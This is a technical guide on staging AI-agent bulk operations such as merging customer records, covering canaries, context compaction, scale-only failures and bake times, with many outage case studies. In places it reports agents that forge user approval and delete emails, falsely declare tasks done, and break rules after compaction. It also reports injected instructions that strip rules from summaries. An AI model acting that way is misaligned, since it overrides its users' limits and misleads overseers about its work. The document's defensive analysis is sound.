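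A canary of 50 pairs gives the agent little opportunity to lose track of which merges it has completed. After compaction, the agent relies mainly on the summary for what it has already done. If the summary lists a planned merge as finished, the agent will probably skip it and report it as done. In the full run, a program should therefore compare the agent's report with the gate's list of completed merges.

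Agents can also invent approvals. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it called the deletion tool at the same time as it asked for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails. Ying and colleagues also observed agents that declared a task complete while activity they should have contained continued.

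### Parallel agents that collide

Dividing the run among several agents shortens each session, but the agents can then interfere with each other. Suppose two agents read the same customer records, and one then merges records A and B. If the other tries to merge the old B with C, the request may fail, or the agent may look for the missing customer and choose the wrong one.

A canary run by a single agent can't reveal such a collision, and even a canary run by several agents will rarely contain one. If 100 records on the list each belong to two pairs, a random canary of 50 pairs out of 4,000 has only about a 1.5% chance of including both pairs for any of them. If the company then divides the list at random among twenty agents, about 95 of the 100 overlaps will be split between two agents. Assigning all pairs that share a record to the same agent prevents this. If that isn't possible, the canary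 should run at least two agents at the same time and deliberately include some overlapping pairs.

### A fresh session for every batch

The most direct remedy is to end each session well before compaction. In the merge, a script could start a new session with the full instructions for every 50 pairs. The run would then consist of 80 sessions of about 60,000 tokens each, one of which would be the canary. The agent would judge the last 50 pairs under the same conditions as the first 50.

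The gaze study gives this some indirect support, since GPT-5.4 did better with smaller batches. Salle and colleagues suggest dividing long tasks among agents with fresh contexts, but they leave the comparison with compaction to future work.

The script should end a session when it reaches a set number of tokens, because a single customer with thousands of activities could fill the context. An ordinary program should start the sessions, since an agent that coordinates 80 others builds up a long history. The agent also starts each session without what it discovered in earlier ones, for example that a branch enters its own telephone number for every customer. Someone has to add such discoveries to the written rule, which changes the procedure and requires a new canary.

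Some work can't be split up this way. For example, an agent that restructures a large program may need to remember why it made a decision several hours earlier.

### Rules stored outside the conversation

If a session has to be long, the surrounding program can store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. It reduced violations from 30% to 0% in the main tests and took about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the rules didn't make them refuse legitimate work.

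Putting a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that many programs exclude from compaction, gave the same protection in Chen's tests. Storing it in the agent's memory did not, because the program loaded the memory into the conversation and then summarised it with everything else. Compaction raised violations of rules stored this way by 45 percentage points. After the deletions, Yue's agent reported that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule, but this helps only if OpenClaw reloads that memory after every compaction.

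Users often add rules during a session, so Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list. This preserved over 90% of all rules, but only 88% of those that, like Yue's, restricted the agent's actions.

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen's result may look better because Chen's agents faced a single forbidden request, while Wang's inbox agent kept working with the deletion tool available. Chen also found that a forged operator notice that the pinned rules no longer applied led to violations in 17% of runs. Pinning therefore complements a gate outside the agent but can't replace it.

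An attacker can also manipulate the summary. Chen hid instructions in material the agent read, telling it to leave the rules out of its summary. With the most effective wording for each model, violations occurred in 65–100% of runs for three models. In a customer table, such instructions could be in the notes of a single record. A canary would probably not include that record, and even if it did, a short session would end before the agent wrote a summary.

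### A canary as long as the full session

A *length-matched canary* runs as long as the longest session planned for the operation and passes through as many compactions. It can reveal lost rules, loops and skipped items that a short canary can't.

A canary that can catch this kind of failure has to be large. A lost rule affects everything after the compaction, so the number of sessions matters more than the number of records. If 30% of sessions go wrong, as in the inbox experiment, one full-length session has a 30% chance of showing the failure. Nine sessions are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 59 if only 5% of sessions go wrong. Even nine sessions of 200 pairs, just long enough to include one compaction each, would use up 1,800 of the 4,000 pairs.

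These sessions should therefore be rehearsals that don't change real records. The agent works through the list in a sandbox that accepts its merge requests, and a program records any request that breaks a rule. The agent must still have the merge tool, because Ying and colleagues found no violations where the agent had no means of committing one. The rehearsal should also include a point where the rule matters, such as the end of an approved wave with more pairs waiting. Since no real records change, the company can reuse the same pairs each time.

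Filling most of the context before the canary starts is a better shortcut than lowering the compaction threshold. The agent could judge 150 pairs without merging any, then start on the 50 real canary pairs, so that compaction comes after the twentieth merge. Lowering the threshold so that compaction comes after 20 pairs would use fewer tokens, but it would make the test too easy because shorter histories are easier to summarize. In one set of Wang and colleagues' tests, the best summaries kept about 90% of the rules from a 10,000-token history, compared with 36% at 100,000 tokens.

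During the real run, the gate can also treat every compaction as the end of a wave. It then blocks further merges until a program or a person has read the new summary, usually less than a page or two, and confirmed that it still contains every rule. In Chen's comparison, agents broke no rules in the 90 runs where the rule had survived, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at about 3%. But Wang and colleagues saw deletions in two of 25 sessions where the rule had survived, so the gate still has to check each request.

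## Failures in the affected systems that appear only at full scale

Even if an agent handles every item the same way, a bulk run can cause failures that the canary could not have revealed, because other systems react to the run as a whole. A *scale-only failure* has zero probability per item until the run exceeds some size, *T*, which may be a total number of items, a number of items per minute, or the share of the table already changed.

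The statistics of rare errors don't apply to failures that appear only at full scale. When a script damages a fixed share of records, each clean record makes a high error rate less plausible. But if a system fails only after more than *T* items, a canary of up to *T* items will be clean whether or not that limit exists, so a clean result doesn't help the reviewer tell whether it does.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that merging all 4,000 pairs in one day will hit some limit. It instead merges them in 80 canaries of 50, one a day, and sees no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate per item is probably below 0.075%. But if the company later merges another 4,000 pairs in one day, the chance of hitting a limit is still about 20%, because the canaries ruled out only daily limits below 50.

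### Quotas, locks and queues

The simplest such failure is exceeding a quota. Say a service allows the company 10,000 requests a day, and each merge takes three requests, two to read the records and one to merge them. The canary uses 150 requests, but the full list needs 12,000. After 3,333 merges, requests start to fail, including those from any other program that shares the quota, such as the one that saves new orders.

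A queue can hide the problem for longer. If the agent merges a hundred contacts a minute and the invoicing system copies ten changed contacts a minute, the canary's 50 changes clear in five minutes. The agent finishes the last wave of 2,750 in less than half an hour, but the invoicing system needs over four and a half hours to catch up and sends invoices to old addresses in the meantime.

A lock makes programs take turns with shared data, so the delay grows with how many programs are waiting and how long each one takes. Cloudflare (2026) describes a database table that hundreds of its internal teams shared. Engineers divided the table by team as well as by day, which split it into more parts. They expected no slowdown, because each query would still read the same number of parts. But each query first had to lock and copy the list of all the parts, including those it didn't need.

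Two months after the migration began, each copy of the table had 30,000 parts, and the jobs that produce most of Cloudflare's bills were close to missing their daily deadline. Queries spent more than half their time waiting for the lock. The usual measurements looked normal, and the engineers took several days to find the first clue, which came from plotting query time against the total number of parts. The passage of time mattered only because parts kept accumulating, so a long wait after a small first slice would not have revealed the problem.

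### Overload that outlasts its cause

Most overloads end when the extra work stops, but sometimes a feedback loop keeps the system overloaded after the temporary trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system vulnerable to such a failure. A database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps recent answers ready for reuse, handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database.

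A similar failure happened at Slack (2022) during a staged upgrade of the software that tracks which servers are available. Each time the software restarted on a cache server, another program replaced that server with an empty one. The first two steps, each covering 25% of the machines, went well, but the third, at the busiest time of day, set off a cascading failure.

Retries are the most common feedback loop. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. After a short surge, the system either recovers or collapses. A rough calculation puts the boundary near a queue of 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to work through. If the queue is well below that, answers arrive before anyone retries,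 and the spare capacity of five requests per step clears it. If it is well above, every new request arrives at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more requests per step and the queue keeps growing after the surge ends.

An agent that sends this server 50 extra requests at once does no lasting harm, but if it sends 1,000, other clients' retries will sustain the overload even after the agent is stopped. Agents can also add their own retries, since a model may well resend a request that times out, and twenty parallel agents may do so at the same moment.

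Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and they attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, but milder incidents may be missing because companies mostly publish reports on severe ones. In over half the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by rejecting requests.

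In the simulation, the failure disappears if clients use *exponential backoff*, waiting longer before each retry. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting. Backoff should also include a random delay so that clients don't all return together. According to Google's report on a June 2025 outage, which its customer Ventrata reproduces, programs overloaded a shared database as they restarted because they lacked such a delay. In one large region, the problem took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve.

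### Limits on the total

Some limits apply to the total across all items, so checking items one by one can't show whether the full run will exceed them. Suppose an agent gives a $20 credit to each of 4,000 customers whose deliveries were late. A canary of 50 customers costs $1,000 and every credit in it is correct, but the full run costs $80,000 and the budget is $50,000. Stock can also run out if the agent sends each customer a replacement part and the warehouse holds only 600.

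Uniqueness rules can break suddenly as a batch grows, because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and any pair can clash. If the agent assigns random reference numbers from a million possibilities, the expected number of clashes is *n*(*n* − 1)/2,000,000. That is about 0.001 for a canary of 50, eight for 4,000 customers and 1,250 for all 50,000, so the canary is very unlikely to reveal the problem.

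The people making a change may not know that a limit exists. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), a relatively small addition of capacity triggered an outage of Kinesis, Amazon's service for processing data streams. The added capacity pushed the number of threads (tasks that a server runs in parallel) over a system limit.

### Items that change each other

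One merge can change which records match next. Suppose the agent correctly merges two records for Anna Berg, one of which lists her office's shared e-mail address. If the agent then searches for duplicates again, the combined record may match the records of nine colleagues who use the same address. Merging any of these adds more addresses and telephone numbers, which produce more matches, until the whole office is in one record.

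A random canary seldom includes both of two overlapping pairs, like those in the example of the parallel agents, and it is even less likely to include a longer chain. A canary that samples a random share *q* of the list contains a given group of *k* items with a probability of about *q*^*k*. A canary of 50 pairs out of 4,000 therefore has about two chances in a million of containing a given chain of three merges, while the full run includes every such chain.

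Timing matters when several programs work on the same data. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes programs that update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then unusually slow to apply it. Meanwhile, another program applied a much newer plan. The slow program overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the second program then deleted as outdated, leaving the service with no address. A merge agent that checks its list only at the start of a wave can make the same kind of mistake, which is another reason for the gate to compare the records again immediately before each merge.

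### When nothing untouched is left

Early in a run, the company can compare the changed items with the unchanged ones, and can fall back on the unchanged ones if needed. It loses both options as the run changes the remaining items.

Suppose an agent updates ten servers, each running at 60% of capacity, and each update takes a server offline for an hour. With one offline, the other nine run at 67%. With four offline, the remaining six run at 100%, and updating five at once overloads the rest. In the 2025 AWS outage, automatic health checks removed equipment from service, and some applications failed because the remaining healthy capacity could not handle their load. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity such checks can remove.

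The control group also disappears if the last wave includes it. If calls to customer support rise the following week, the company has no comparable unmerged pairs to check whether the merges are responsible. It should keep the 50 control pairs out of the last wave and merge them only after the final check.

### A change that passed its test and failed in large clusters

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes a change that worked in a small first stage but failed when engineers applied it everywhere. On 10 December 2024, they installed a new monitoring service in a test cluster (a cluster is a group of servers that work together) and saw no problems. The next day, they installed it in all of OpenAI's hundreds of clusters within 29 minutes.

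Every server then began sending resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, the software that manages the cluster. Larger clusters had more servers sending these requests, and each request took more work to process. If both increase in proportion to cluster size, a cluster 50 times as large as the test cluster has 2,500 times the load. The control planes of most large clusters failed, and services could no longer look up each other's addresses. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were unavailable or badly impaired for up to four hours and 22 minutes.

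Engineers had tested the change in a sandbox rather than on a canary cluster, and the rollout had no adequate check on the control planes. Stored addresses kept services working for a while, which hid the failure as the rollout continued. Trying the change on one live cluster first would have helped only if engineers had chosen a large one. They identified the cause within minutes, but removing the monitoring service required the control planes it had overloaded. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests and adding capacity.

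A gradual rollout on live systems can have the same problem. In July 2024, a routine deployment caused a failure in one of the separate units, or cells, that make up Kinesis (AWS, 2024). Unlike other cells, this one handled a very large number of shards with little traffic, and taking its servers in and out of service triggered the failure. Successful deployments to ordinary cells could not have ruled out this failure, so an early slice should include the largest and most unusual units.

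### Reviewers as a limited resource

The people who check an agent's work can become overloaded too. Suppose an agent opens 300 pull requests that each take 20 minutes to review, and the reviewers have ten hours a week between them. They can review a canary of five in under two hours, but the full set takes ten weeks. By then, other changes to the code may have made many of the pull requests obsolete.

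*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the platform in June 2026. The paper reviews 50 documents on how developers are responding, 35 of which describe reviewers who couldn't keep up. The programming language Rust had 1,281 open pull requests.

Treude and Baltes also cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. In the periods when organisations used AI most, the median time in review was more than five times as long as when they used it least, and 31.3% more pull requests went through without review. This comparison can't show that AI alone caused the difference. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Some of these may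 still have been reviewed, because, as Treude and Baltes point out, a review inside a conversation with an agent leaves no comments on the pull request.

A canary's results can overstate how well people will check the later waves. Reviewers may read the first five pull requests closely and skim the next 295, much as Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

Some projects have started to protect their reviewers by restricting who can contribute. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, and the browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. GitHub lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open. An agent's operator can set a similar limit to keep a run from outpacing the reviewers. For example, once the agent has ten open pull requests, it could wait for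 a reviewer to deal with one before opening another.

### Recovery that does not scale

When Atlassian deleted 883 sites by using the wrong IDs, it had backups and knew how to restore a single site, but had no process for restoring hundreds. Each database held data from many customers, most of whom were still using it, so engineers couldn't return a whole database to an earlier state. They had to extract each deleted site's data separately.

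Atlassian's first method created a new site for each deleted one. It took about 70 steps, largely because the new sites had new IDs and many other systems had stored the old ones. A batch took about 48 hours, and restoring every customer this way would have taken three weeks. A second method kept the old IDs, which removed over half of the steps. It took about 12 hours per site, with many sites in progress at once, and restored 771 of the 883 sites in the last few days of the recovery. Atlassian also needed more than 450 support engineers to check the results, and some customers waited up to 14 days.

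The break-even formula for a canary uses the same cost for every repair, but a long list of repairs also makes people wait. If the company's staff can separate six wrongly merged pairs a day, they can fix three on the first day, but with 240, the last customers wait 40 working days. Total waiting time rises from three customer-days to 4,920, a 1,640-fold increase for 80 times as many errors.

Recovery can also cause an overload. After AWS repaired DynamoDB's addresses, another system had to renew its leases (temporary rights to manage a server) on the servers that run customers' programs. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines,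 and the leases were back in place about three hours after the DynamoDB repair.

### Checking for problems of scale

The easiest check is before the run. The preview lists every merge, so a program can compare the requests needed with the quota, count the records that appear in several pairs and estimate the hours of review. For other operations, it can add up the credits or look for duplicate reference numbers. These checks cover the whole list instead of a sample, but they can't find a limit that nobody knows about.

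A load test sends the full volume of work to a copy of the system. It is informative only if the copy is about as large as the real system and has similar traffic. Where that is too expensive, engineers can model the system. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and programs that imitate a service to predict when the service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. A company that subscribes to HubSpot would know too little about how it works internally to model it this way.

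Running a small canary at full speed can reveal limits on requests per second. The company should do this at a busy time, because Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. But a canary of 50 merges, at 20 a second, lasts only two and a half seconds, which is too short for most queues to build up.

It is usually safer to run the later waves no faster than the canary. At one merge a second, all 4,000 take 67 minutes, so this adds little delay. A queue can still grow slowly at that pace. If the agent changes 60 contacts a minute and the invoicing system copies only 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so the check after each wave should include the length of any queues.

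Growing the waves more slowly reduces the damage if the total has an unknown limit. In the merge, the last wave takes the total from 1,250 to 4,000, so the run could exceed a limit of 1,250 by 2,750 merges before the next check. If each wave at most doubled the total, the run could exceed that limit by at most 1,250. Some risk would remain, because the last wave always reaches a total that no earlier wave has tested.

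Waves are more helpful when a problem develops gradually. Suppose a page takes 200 milliseconds to load after 50 merges, 210 after 250 and 260 after 1,250. If this trend continues, the page will take about 400 milliseconds after 4,000 merges, and the company can decide in advance whether that is acceptable. With a quota, there is no such warning unless someone tracks how much of it remains.

None of these checks is complete, so the company should also practise a large recovery. After the 2022 incident, Atlassian promised to practise restoring large sets of sites regularly, and to test the restoration before any future mass deletion. OpenAI planned emergency access to its control planes that would work even during an overload. For the merge, the company can make 60 wrong merges in a sandbox and have its staff repair them. If they repair only 30 in the time allowed, the company should lower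 the run's limit on wrong merges from 60 to 30.

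## Delayed effects and how long to wait

A run can stay below every quota and still do harm that appears only weeks later. In the customer merge, a half-hour bake time is long enough for HubSpot to finish syncing, but not for a daughter to notice that her order updates now go to her mother.

Three separate delays can outlast the bake time:

- **Onset** is the time until the change does any harm. If an agent enters a wrong tax code for a customer, nothing happens until the company next sends that customer an invoice.
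- **Visibility** is the time until somebody could notice the harm. The customer may not read the invoice for two weeks.
- **Attribution** is the time until somebody connects the harm with the run. Support staff may take the first complaint for a typing mistake and correct only that record.

The company can shorten onset by triggering the event early, and shorten visibility by checking records directly. It can speed up attribution by marking each changed record with the run's name and the date, so that whoever answers a complaint sees them.

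### Adding time to the detection formula

The earlier formula gives the chance that a random canary contains a damaged record. A reviewer can detect the damage only if it is also visible by the time of the check. If *F*(*T*) is the share of errors that are visible by time *T*, the detection power is

1 − (1 − *pF*(*T*))^*n*

where, as before, *p* is the share of damaged records, *n* is the size of the canary, and the reviewer recognises every visible error.

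Suppose an agent rewrites the tax codes of 50,000 customers and gets 1% of them wrong. About 2% of customers receive an invoice on any given day, so about 2% of the errors are visible after one day. The monthly billing run reveals 95% of the errors, and the rest belong to customers who pay once a year.

| Canary | Check after one day | Check after the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 2% | 62% |
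| 1,000 records | 18% | >99.9% |

Making the canary ten times larger raises the detection power from 2% to 18%, but it also damages about ten records instead of one. Waiting for the billing run with the original canary raises the power to 62%. When *p* is small, detection power depends almost entirely on *n* × *F*(*T*), so waiting for the billing run has the same effect here as making the canary 47 times larger. If *F*(*T*) is zero, detection power is zero at any canary size.

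The rule of three changes in the same way, from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *F*(*T*)). The error rate could still be 15% after 1,000 records have stayed clean for one day, but it is probably below about 3% after 100 records have stayed clean through a billing run.

The formula assumes that errors surface at different times. If an agent gives 4,000 software licences the same wrong expiry date, they all fail on the same day, and a canary of any size shows no errors until then. If a shared fault like this has a 30% chance of appearing within a week, no canary has more than a 30% chance of detecting it in that time.

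A company can estimate *F*(*T*) from how long its past errors took to surface, but this estimate will be too optimistic because it leaves out errors not yet found. Listing every process that reads the changed field and looking up when each one next runs is often better. Google advises that a canary should last at least as long as one complete job when a system processes long jobs. For the tax codes, that job is the billing run.

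### How much a wait is worth

The break-even condition for a canary also limits how long to wait. Suppose the tax codes have a 10% chance of being faulty in this way, and each wrong code costs $40 to repair. Running a canary of 100 and waiting for the billing run then prevents nearly $1,200 of expected damage. If each day of delay costs $20, waiting is worthwhile for up to 59 days. At $50 a day, the limit is 23 days, which may be too short to reach the next billing run.

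The company can often avoid this choice by starting the canary three days before the billing run instead of the day after it. It can also produce the canary customers' next invoices early without sending them.

Long waits also make operations overlap. Google points out that a team that releases software every day can't run week-long canaries one at a time, and strongly advises against running several at once because they can distort each other's results. A company that carries out 50 bulk operations a year and waits a month after each canary will have about four in progress at any time, so a complaint could be about any of them.

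### Waiting rules at Amazon and Microsoft

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the company's software releases in an article reprinted in its comments to NIST, the US standards agency (Amazon Web Services, 2021). A typical release waits at least one hour after the first server in each stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. It reaches every region in four or five business days.

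The early waits are longer because engineers know least about the change then. Later ones can be shorter, partly because the first region has been running the change all along. Amazon also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular kind, because few faults show up in an idle system. Similarly, the gate in the tax-code run could stay closed until at least 90 of the 100 canary customers have received an invoice.

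Amazon avoids starting releases at night, at weekends and on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond. Many teams also avoid Fridays and late afternoons, since a fault may take hours to surface. For an urgent security fix, a team can shorten the waits but not skip the stages. Some of the company's most senior engineers must first examine the change, and the team watches the release as it happens.

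Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring bake times in "hours and days rather than minutes", so that people in different regions and with different tasks have time to use the changed system. For its own online services, Microsoft counts busy periods, such as workdays, before a release moves to the next group of users. This is a better measure than hours alone, because a change released at six on Friday evening has had 60 hours of bake time by six on Monday morning but no workdays.

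Some faults appear only when something else breaks, and Microsoft can't predict when that will happen. It runs stress tests and simulated failures in the regions that receive changes first, which can expose such faults earlier.

These rules suit software that people use constantly. In any week without a billing run, the wrong tax codes would pass through Amazon's whole schedule undetected.

A check that runs too early can miss a failure that is delayed even briefly. In October 2025, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for directing web traffic, suffered outages. According to *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a personal blog post by mohitmishra786, servers reported being healthy before a delayed clean-up step had run, so incompatible settings passed the early stages. Microsoft's repairs are consistent with this account. The company made the servers process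 new settings immediately instead of in the background, and it added stages with longer bake times.

### Tracing a late fault to its cause

The later a fault appears, the more other changes could have caused it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had more than 300 software rollouts a day when *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described the system that decides which ones to stop.

Gandalf analyses faults at two speeds. A fast analysis covers the hour before and the hour after each update on each machine and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. It catches most catastrophic faults, which usually appear within an hour. A slower analysis covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

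To find the cause, Gandalf counts each fault as a vote against every update that the same machine received earlier. It adds up the votes over four periods: the first hour after the update, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and all the time since. Faults of the same kind in the 72 hours before the update count in its favour, because the update can't have caused them. The score for an update is

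Σ *w*ᵢ × log[(*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1)]

where *P*ᵢ is the number of votes in period *i*, *B* is the number of earlier faults, and the weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Only periods with more votes than earlier faults count. A fault in the first hour counts in all four periods, while one on the fifth day counts only in the last. If 20 machines crash within an hour of an update and none crashed before it, the score is five times as high as if they had crashed on the second or third day.

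Gandalf then checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the update, using a threshold of 80%. It also gradually reduces the blame it assigns to older updates, because a new fault that resembles an earlier one often has a different cause.

In one case, machines crashed 24 to 72 hours after a network update because the upgrade script had missed one version of the hardware. Gandalf identified the right update among the many under way. Over eight months, it caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' machines and their hosts, and about 92% of its warnings there were correct. No bad rollout of that software caused a major outage. Gandalf also cut the time to release updates across Azure by more than half, so better detection reduced the need to wait.

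Gandalf still made mistakes when the harm began long after the change. One faulty update deleted an important folder, which caused no trouble until a customer's operating system update needed it. Gandalf attributed the problem to the customer's update. People can also resist a correct attribution. Li and colleagues describe a team that dismissed a warning as irrelevant and bypassed it, then found the fault in its own software after a second warning.

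A company that merges 4,000 pairs of customer records has far too little data for a system like this. But it can record when the agent merged each pair, and compare complaints from customers with merged records to those from the control group throughout the waiting period.

### A deletion that went unnoticed for a month

Google Music let people store and play their own music collections. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable systems, describes how a program meant to remove tracks that users had deleted also removed tracks they wanted to keep. A redesigned version first ran on 6 February 2012 and removed the references linking tracks to their audio files. Nothing seemed wrong, so engineers let a second stage delete the audio too.

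On 6 March, 29 days after the first run, a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. Staff first investigated a possible streaming problem. The next day, an engineer traced a missing reference to the deletion program, and by 8 March the team knew that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references belonging to 21,000 users.

The damage began immediately, and tracing its cause took about a day once someone had complained. Most of the delay came before the complaint, because people don't notice a missing track until they try to play it. The engineers had divided the operation into two stages, but the check between them couldn't detect the fault. A program that compared each removed track with the users' deletion requests could have found it on the first day.

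The delay also made recovery harder. Google found 436,223 of the tracks on backup tapes, which it had to fetch by truck, and made them available again by 13 March. The program had deleted about 161,000 more before Google could back them up. Most of these were store-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its own copies, but users' computers had to upload the others again.

The cause was a timing error. The program's stages needed temporary copies of the data to be the right age. As the service grew, the stages took longer and the copies were more often out of date. Google redesigned the program and added alerts for unusually large deletions.

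### A blank field that took effect after a year

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that in early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund and left one field blank. The system filled in a default that nobody knew about at the time, a fixed one-year term followed by automatic deletion.

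The deletion followed in May 2024. Google Cloud normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning.

Accounts differ on how far the damage spread. A joint statement published by UniSuper (2024) on 8 May described deletion across both of the fund's "geographies", but Google Cloud later wrote that the incident affected one region and two zones within it. According to both, backups helped the recovery. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that the fund restored all systems within 14 days and lost no member data.

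A canary with a bake time of eleven months would have passed, because the harm took a year to appear. But the wrong setting was in the system from the first day. Google responded to the incident by searching its database and manually reviewing every private cloud of this type, which required no waiting.

A program that checks an agent's canary should read back every field, including those the agent left blank, and list any expiry dates and scheduled actions. If the service doesn't display these dates and actions, testers can move a sandbox's clock forward a year and see what disappears.

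### Why waiting is awkward for an agent

At Amazon, the release program monitors a change throughout the bake time, usually with nobody watching. It reverses the change if an alarm goes off and otherwise promotes it when the time is up. An agent's session is a poor substitute because it may end when the user closes a laptop. Even if the session stays open, compaction may remove the date of the next check or the reason for it.

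The list of items also goes out of date. Suppose staff edit 2% of customer records each week, at random. After a four-week wait, about 15% of the remaining 3,950 pairs, or roughly 590, will include at least one edited record. Some of these may no longer be duplicates, and new duplicates will have appeared that aren't on the list.

The provider may also replace the model during the wait. If it does, a new canary is needed unless the agent has already saved all its decisions for a script to carry out.

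A long wait therefore needs a *durable scheduler*, an ordinary program that stores its plans outside the agent and survives restarts. For the tax codes, it could work like this:

1. When the canary ends, the gate saves the list, the fingerprint of the procedure, and the old and new values of each changed record. It also saves the conditions for the next check, here that the billing run has finished and at least 90 canary customers have received an invoice.
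2. During the wait, a monitoring program compares the canary with the control group every day. It can stop the run at any time, but it can't promote it.
3. When the conditions are met, the scheduler runs the final checks. If the billing run is two days late, the check is two days late too.
4. Before promotion, the scheduler reads the remaining records again, sets aside any that have changed, and confirms that the model and script are the same. It also checks for unrelated faults, since Amazon's releases don't normally start a new stage while an alarm is active.
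5. If a check fails to run or returns no data, the gate stays closed and the scheduler alerts a named person.

The agent doesn't need to remember the wait. If the next wave requires the agent's judgement, the scheduler starts a new session with the original instructions and the saved results. The same records also help with restarting after a crash.

### Soft deletion, quarantine and delayed deletion

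Often the company can let the work continue and postpone only the part it can't undo. In *soft deletion*, a program marks data as deleted and hides it from ordinary users, but administrators can still restore it. According to Google, programs commonly wait 15, 30, 45 or 60 days before destroying the data. Google has found that people report or detect most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so it sees little reason to wait longer.

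The Google Music case shows how much the length of a delay matters. A 14-day delay on the first deletions would have ended more than two weeks before the first complaint. A 30-day delay would have ended on 7 March, the day the engineer found the missing reference. A 60-day delay would have left Google four weeks to restore the tracks.

The storage provider can also protect data by keeping a copy for up to a few weeks after a program deletes it, which Google calls *lazy deletion*. The program itself loses access immediately. This helps when a faulty program bypasses soft deletion. Google's most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion in code they didn't know, especially in programs that process data in bulk, so Google advises building soft deletion into the service itself. An agent that writes a deletion script for a system it has only just examined is in much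 the same position as those developers.

After deleting 883 customer sites in 2022, Atlassian first reduced the number of its systems that could delete sites, and designed soft and delayed deletion for sites and products. It later announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Nobody can use the site during that time, but its administrators see a notice and can ask for it back.

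Suspending a site or disconnecting a storage volume before deleting it prompts complaints while the data is still intact. But suspending a site also interrupts people's work, so a mass suspension needs a canary too.

*Quarantine* works similarly for data that the company moves or hides instead of deleting. An agent tidying a disk can move unwanted files to a separate folder and leave them there for a month. An agent correcting telephone numbers can put the new number in the main field and keep the old one in a spare field.

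HubSpot merges can't be undone, but the agent could first label one record in each pair as a suspected duplicate and exclude it from mailings and staff lists. If the daughter complains that her order updates have stopped, the company can remove the label, and the two histories will still be separate. This tests whether the two records belong to one person, but not how the real merge affects workflows or the Salesforce sync, so the merge still needs its own canary.

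These methods require companies to keep paying to store the data, and privacy rules may require them to destroy it within a reasonable time. Reversal also becomes harder as people continue to work. If staff add three weeks of notes to the wrong customer's record, restoring the hidden record doesn't move the notes to it. The agent shouldn't have permission to empty the quarantine early, or the delay won't be reliable. For e-mails, the equivalent is to hold each message for a while before sending it.

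### When no practical wait is long enough

Some errors stay hidden for longer than any company would wait. An annual tax return may be the first process to use a field that the agent changed eleven months earlier. In other cases *F*(*T*) levels off below 100% because some of the people affected never notice or never complain. If half of the customers who stop receiving renewal reminders leave without complaining, *F*(*T*) never exceeds 50%, however long the bake time.

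The company then has to look for the errors itself. Google runs programs, most of them daily, that search Gmail's stored data for inconsistencies, and it reports that Gmail's developers rely on them to catch such faults within 24 hours. The largest check takes more than a day, so Google divides it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part a day. A company can likewise keep running its invariant checks long after the last wave of a bulk operation.

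The agent should also keep the old values for longer than an error could plausibly take to surface, because a backup overwritten after 30 days is no help with an error discovered on day 40. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

If the company repeats an operation regularly, earlier runs can serve as canaries with a long bake time. Before merging this year's duplicates, it can examine a random sample of last year's merges, which have been through twelve billing runs and a tax return. What it finds applies to the new run only if the matching rule and the kinds of records are the same.

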